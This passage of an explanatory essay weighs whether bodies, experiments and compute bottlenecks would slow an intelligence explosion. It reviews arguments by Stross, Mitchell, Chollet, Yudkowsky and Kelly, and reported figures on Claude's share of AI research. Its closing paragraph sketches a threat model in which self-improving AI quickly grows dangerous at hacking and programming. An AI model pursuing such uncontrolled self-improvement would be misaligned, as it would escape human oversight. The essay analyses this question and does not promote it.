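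The rising difficulty of research is a stronger objection, but it isn't decisive. Transistor counts kept growing exponentially for decades, even though each doubling became harder, because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. If AI systems can do the research, engineers can increase the supply of research by copying them. An intelligence explosion then depends on whether that supply grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't show this would happen, but he doesn't rule it out.

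None of his reasons depends on brain anatomy. For example, a chip factory would have the same price even if the neocortex did all human thinking and the rest of the brain hindered it. His conclusion also doesn't rule out superintelligence, because a machine could far exceed the best human minds without being as far above them as they are above mice, and it could take decades to get there.

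## Does the case for an intelligence explosion fail if thinking needs a body or experiments?

The case probably doesn't fail, though the need for experiments could make an explosion slower and more uneven than many of its supporters expect. A machine without a body can have people do physical tasks for it. But even if it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, an experiment on ageing in mice still has to run for as long as the mice take to age.

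### What aeroplanes prove about thinking

In June 2011 the science fiction writer Charles Stross explained why he didn't expect a singularity in a blog post, *Three arguments against the singularity*. He called human intelligence "an emergent phenomenon of human physiology" that lasted because it helped our ancestors survive. He thought a machine would have little use for this kind of intelligence, and its owners even less. They would want it to understand requests, but they wouldn't want it to sleep or to have laziness, moods or wishes of its own. He thought an AI that treated its owner's needs as its own would be extremely unlikely to make itself cleverer.

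Stross admitted that he couldn't prove any of this. Most of it is a risky guess about what people will want to build, because someone who wants a machine to do research also wants it to plan and to solve unfamiliar problems. His remark about physiology is more interesting, but even if human intelligence comes from human physiology, other kinds of intelligence may not have to.

Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence wrote a rebuttal, and Alex Knapp of Forbes then sided with Stross. According to Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*, Knapp accused Anissimov of "magical thinking" for supposing that engineers could work around not knowing how people think, though he later apologised for the phrase. Anissimov replied that people didn't have to copy birds to fly, fish to build submarines or horses to build cars, so they shouldn't have to copy a human brain exactly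 to build an intelligent machine.

The analogy refutes the general principle that a machine can do what an animal does only by copying the animal. Anyone who thinks intelligence is an exception has to explain why. But Anissimov also assumed that engineers can leave out the body, which the analogy doesn't support. An aeroplane has no feathers and doesn't flap, but it does have wings, because it has to push air downwards to stay up. We can't tell from aeroplanes whether intelligence needs a body, as an aeroplane needs wings, or can do without one, as an aeroplane does without feathers.

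Flying is also easier to define than thinking. Stross compared the debate over runaway AI to asking in 1901 whether a machine with flapping wings would eventually lay eggs. He had a point, since an aeroplane flies faster than any bird but can't land on a twig or produce more aeroplanes. But an intelligence explosion needs machines that are very good at AI research, and those machines could be hopeless at many other things that people do.

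Anissimov's analogy leaves out that people had to experiment to build aeroplanes, even though they didn't have to copy birds. The Wright brothers' gliders produced less lift than the published figures had led them to expect, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes.

The economist Robin Hanson thought Stross had barely addressed the main questions. In Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, he wrote that the differences between AI and people are little help in predicting when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. Knapp's evidence is also out of date. According to Discover's account of the dispute, Knapp thought people were much better than computers at chess strategy. Six years later, AlphaZero taught itself to play better than any human.

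Futurismic also reprinted part of an essay in which the molecular biologist Athena Andreadis gave a more specific reason to think bodies matter. She wrote that much of the brain handles signals from the body, and that without them it could misjudge the world to the point of hallucinating, as people do on a small scale when they feel pain in a lost limb. This is a serious problem for copying a particular person's brain into a computer, unless the computer also simulates the body. It doesn't apply to a machine that never had circuits for a body, and Andreadis said in the comments that she was arguing against copying people, not against every non-biological mind.

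### Does a body add computing power or information?

Ten years later, Mitchell made a more careful case in a 2021 paper that named four mistakes behind overconfident predictions about AI. Researchers treat success at one narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. They assume that whatever people find hard is hard for machines too. They describe programs with words such as "understand" and then take those words literally. And they think intelligence is all in the brain.

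She traced the fourth mistake to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who proposed that a system for manipulating symbols, much like a digital computer, has everything general intelligence requires. In her view, the makers of neural networks stopped using symbols but still assumed that general intelligence needs no body. She described their networks as brains in vats, which take in data passively and never act on the world. She criticized Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match the brain for making the same assumption.

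Her evidence is about people, whose brain areas for thinking have rich connections with those for sensing and moving, and whose everyday language is full of bodily metaphors. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop held by a project she led, gives a milder version of her claim. According to the report, she thinks intelligence is hard to understand without considering the brain's body and surroundings, though she doesn't think anything over and above the brain is responsible for it. This version is easier to accept, but it's advice for people who study brains, and engineers may not need it.

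The paper got a mixed reception on forums about AI risk. Eevee (2021), who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, took its points seriously and raised their estimate of how hard general AI would be to build. But Eevee thought embodied cognition could show at most that a mind without a body is harder to make, not that making one is impossible.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called embodied cognition "a very slippery concept". If it means that concepts draw on more than one sense, CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with text, already qualified. If it means that thought is closely tied to perception and action, any program that learns by acting and receiving rewards also qualified. Mitchell could fairly answer that CLIP has much less contact with the world than a child does, but she would then have to say how much contact is enough, and for what.

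Ngo also used her second mistake to argue that mathematics and physics might prove easier for machines than people expected, as chess and Go had. Another user, Bill Benzon, replied that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics and physics have no such boundaries. Astra's scores on research-level problems suggest that Ngo was right about mathematics. Physics is different because a theory has to match the world as well as be consistent, and checking that requires observation.

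*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, interpreted the fourth mistake as a claim about computing power. The reviewer suggested that people doing geometry might also use their eyes, arms and hands to work things out, in which case a machine would need more than Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. But even if the body multiplied the total by 100, it would be 10<sup>17</sup>, the top of the range Carlsmith already considered plausible. The reviewer didn't think such a factor would matter in the long run.

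A commenter replied that even this was far too generous, because nearly all the computing happens in the brain. A person counting on three fingers stores almost nothing in them, compared with the 344 terabytes the commenter estimated for the brain's connections. The commenter then offered a better reason a body might matter, which is that it lets a learner run experiments.

Suppose a robot and a program are both learning how toy blocks behave. The program watches thousands of hours of video. The robot pushes a block, then leaves it alone, and compares the results. Because only the push has changed, the robot learns what the push caused. In the video, a tower might fall just after a child laughs, and the program would have to work out from many other scenes that laughing doesn't knock towers down. The commenter added that the machine's body need not look human, and that the system could learn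 later from its robots' recordings.

On this account, a body supplies information, which the reviewer's factor of 100 doesn't account for. But the information doesn't have to come through the learner's own body. A program can learn from an experiment someone else carried out, as long as the program can choose the experiment or the experiment happens to answer its question.

### Chollet's bottleneck

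François Chollet, a software engineer who later devised the first of the ARC tests, went further in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence." If he is right, the limit claim is wrong, because freeing the neocortex from the rest of the brain would not remove the bottleneck. For the same reason, building a better artificial brain would achieve little.

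To support this, he imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He also cited children who grew up without human company and never learned to speak, and the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The theorem counts every possible problem equally, including those from worlds where the past is no guide to the future. We don't live in such a world, so on the problems that actually come up, a method can do much better than guessing. People even managed to work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors had been.

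He was less worried by the octopus, since people with good controls could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learned to fly aeroplanes. As for the isolated children, babies normally had company throughout human evolution, so natural selection didn't favour brains that could develop without it. The children show what human brains need, but they don't rule out an engineer storing the information that company provides in a machine. Language models now get much of that information from text.

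Yudkowsky used coin tosses to explain how a general learner works. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin, which may be biased, and sees *M* heads and *N* tails. A rule known as Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next toss will be heads:

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. It works for any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always expects 73% heads. But if the coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails, the rule keeps giving heads a probability of about 1/2, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every toss. So a cleverer learner can learn more from the same tosses.

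A faster mind can learn only so much from the same observations. Suppose a coin comes up heads 73% of the time, with no pattern to the tosses. After 12 tosses, a good estimate of the heads rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. After 200 tosses the typical error falls to about 3 points, and reducing it to 0.3 takes about 20,000 tosses. A mind that thought a million times faster but saw the same 12 tosses would have the same error. It could do better only by learning something else about the coin, such as its exact shape, which would take another observation.

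### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky had earlier made a much bolder claim about how little data a powerful mind needs. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the people of an imaginary Earth, who are on average much cleverer than we are, see the stars change brightness in a pattern and realise that it is a message. Over many years they work out the physics of the world it came from. They learn that they live in a computer simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than they do, and they outwit them.

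He used the story to argue that people underestimate how much information a little data contains. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and be considering it as a hypothesis, though perhaps ranking it behind Newton's theory.

That qualification matters a lot, because three webcam frames of a falling apple can't distinguish Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's. A webcam takes about 30 pictures a second, so an apple that starts from rest falls about 2.2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by around one part in a billion, which over 2.2 centimetres is a small fraction of the width of an atom. No webcam could detect that. The frames also fit many other theories, including one in which gravity never weakens with distance.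 The mind couldn't even tell from the positions alone whether it was seeing a small apple nearby or a large one farther away.

Yudkowsky could reply that a good reasoner also considers how simple each theory is. His answer to Chollet describes an ideal method, Solomonoff induction, which does this exactly. It treats each theory as a computer program and halves the theory's starting probability for every extra bit in the program. A theory that needs 10 more bits than its rival starts out 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times less likely. But the simpler theory isn't always true, and the method can change its ranking of two theories only when it sees data that one of them predicts better. (It would also take unlimited computing power, so no real machine could use it in full.)

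Good reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, so the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that place. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter near the Sun was responsible, perhaps a planet, which people later called Vulcan. His reasoning was much the same, but Vulcan didn't exist. Astronomers could only tell which inference was right by looking through telescopes.

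Mercury is also the best example in Yudkowsky's favor. Einstein explained its orbit in 1915 with general relativity, more than half a century after Le Verrier described the problem. A better thinker with the same mathematics might have explained it decades earlier without any new observations of Mercury. People could already have the data for many other discoveries like this, and an AI that has read most of the scientific literature starts with far more information than three pictures of an apple.

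### Borrowed hands and slow experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as aging "thinkism", in a 2008 essay of that title. He argued that no mind, however intelligent, could work out why cells age just by reading everything written about the human body, because the necessary facts aren't in the literature yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and these take time because cells age slowly.

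Kelly is right whenever the existing data fit several theories, but clever people often need far fewer experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 barrels of wine contains a poison that takes a month to kill a mouse. Someone who tested one barrel at a time could need 999 months, or 83 years. A cleverer researcher would give every barrel a ten-digit binary number and use ten mice. The first mouse would drink a mixture from every barrel whose first digit is 1, the second from every barrel whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one month, the pattern of dead and living mice would reveal the poisoned barrel's number.

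Intelligence has reduced the testing time from 83 years to a month, but a better plan for using the mice can't reduce it further, because the poison wouldn't act any faster. Nine mice wouldn't be enough either, since nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 barrels, while ten can distinguish 1,024. A chemist might invent a test that takes a minute, but only if somebody has already learned enough about the poison. Real experiments are also noisier than this puzzle and rarely divide the possibilities so neatly.

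AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, bears on Kelly's argument in a similar way. Laboratories once needed months or years to determine the shape of a difficult protein, and AlphaFold can often predict one in minutes. But it learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that experimenters worked out over about half a century.

The machine doesn't need its own body for any of these experiments. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and asked it to carry out some well-known chemical reactions. It looked up the procedures, calculated the quantities and wrote the code that controlled the equipment. People moved the sample plates between devices but didn't make the decisions. A more capable system could do the same with thousands of laboratories and pay people to do whatever the equipment couldn't.

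So a task can need experiments without needing a body:

| Task | Does the system need its own body? | Does it need new observations? | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | No | No | Only its own calculations |
| Improve a method of training AI | No | Yes, from computers | Chips and training runs |
| Find a drug that slows ageing | No, if people or laboratory robots help | Yes | Animals and patients to age |
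| Cook in a stranger's kitchen | Yes | Yes | Practice with real objects |

Waiting for results could become the main thing that slows a fast machine's research. A study of ageing in mice takes about three years. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do about 300 years' worth of human thinking in that time. It could use the time to plan and to run thousands of other studies at once. But if each study depends on the result of the one before, five of them will still take about 15 years, however many laboratories the machine controls.

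### When the experiments run on computers

AI research matters most for an intelligence explosion. A researcher who has an idea for training a model better can write code, train a small model and see whether the idea works. An AI system can do all of that without hands and learn the result in hours instead of years. So even if Kelly is entirely right about biology, AI could still improve quickly at designing AI.

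However, those experiments can be slow. The largest training runs occupy huge numbers of chips for months, and smaller runs can't always replace them, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A million copies of an AI researcher would also have to share the company's chips. If waiting for training runs takes up 60% of a project, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast researchers would finish it only 1.67 times as fast.

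A supporter of the explosion would answer that better researchers would think of experiments that need fewer resources, as the owner of the barrels did. Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on staff and computing at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. More research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power in one of their two models, but not in the one that allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI systems. The question is still open, since the data cover only four companies and the two models disagree, and it matters more to the speed of an explosion than Stross's or Mitchell's arguments about bodies.

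In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting a high figure because it sells Claude.

Leading 26% of the work is also different from making research 26% faster. Suppose, very generously, that the 26% is a share of research time and that Claude does its part instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. By the same calculation, research would go 10 times as fast if Claude's share rose to 90%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. The speedup could therefore stay modest for some time and then grow very quickly, unless the part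 that Claude can't take over consists of waiting for training runs.

In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in AI research, in which better AI speeds up work on improving AI, were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. This fits the rough figure of 1.35, since a gain of that size could easily disappear as problems get harder. But they were judging a single moment, and Anthropic's figure had risen from almost nothing in six months.

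If the loop does become strong enough, the system's abilities will probably improve unevenly. It could quickly become much better at mathematics, programming and breaking into computers, because it can check its work in all three without physical experiments. Those abilities alone might make it very powerful or dangerous. It could surpass every human programmer within months and still need years to find out whether a drug slows ageing in people.
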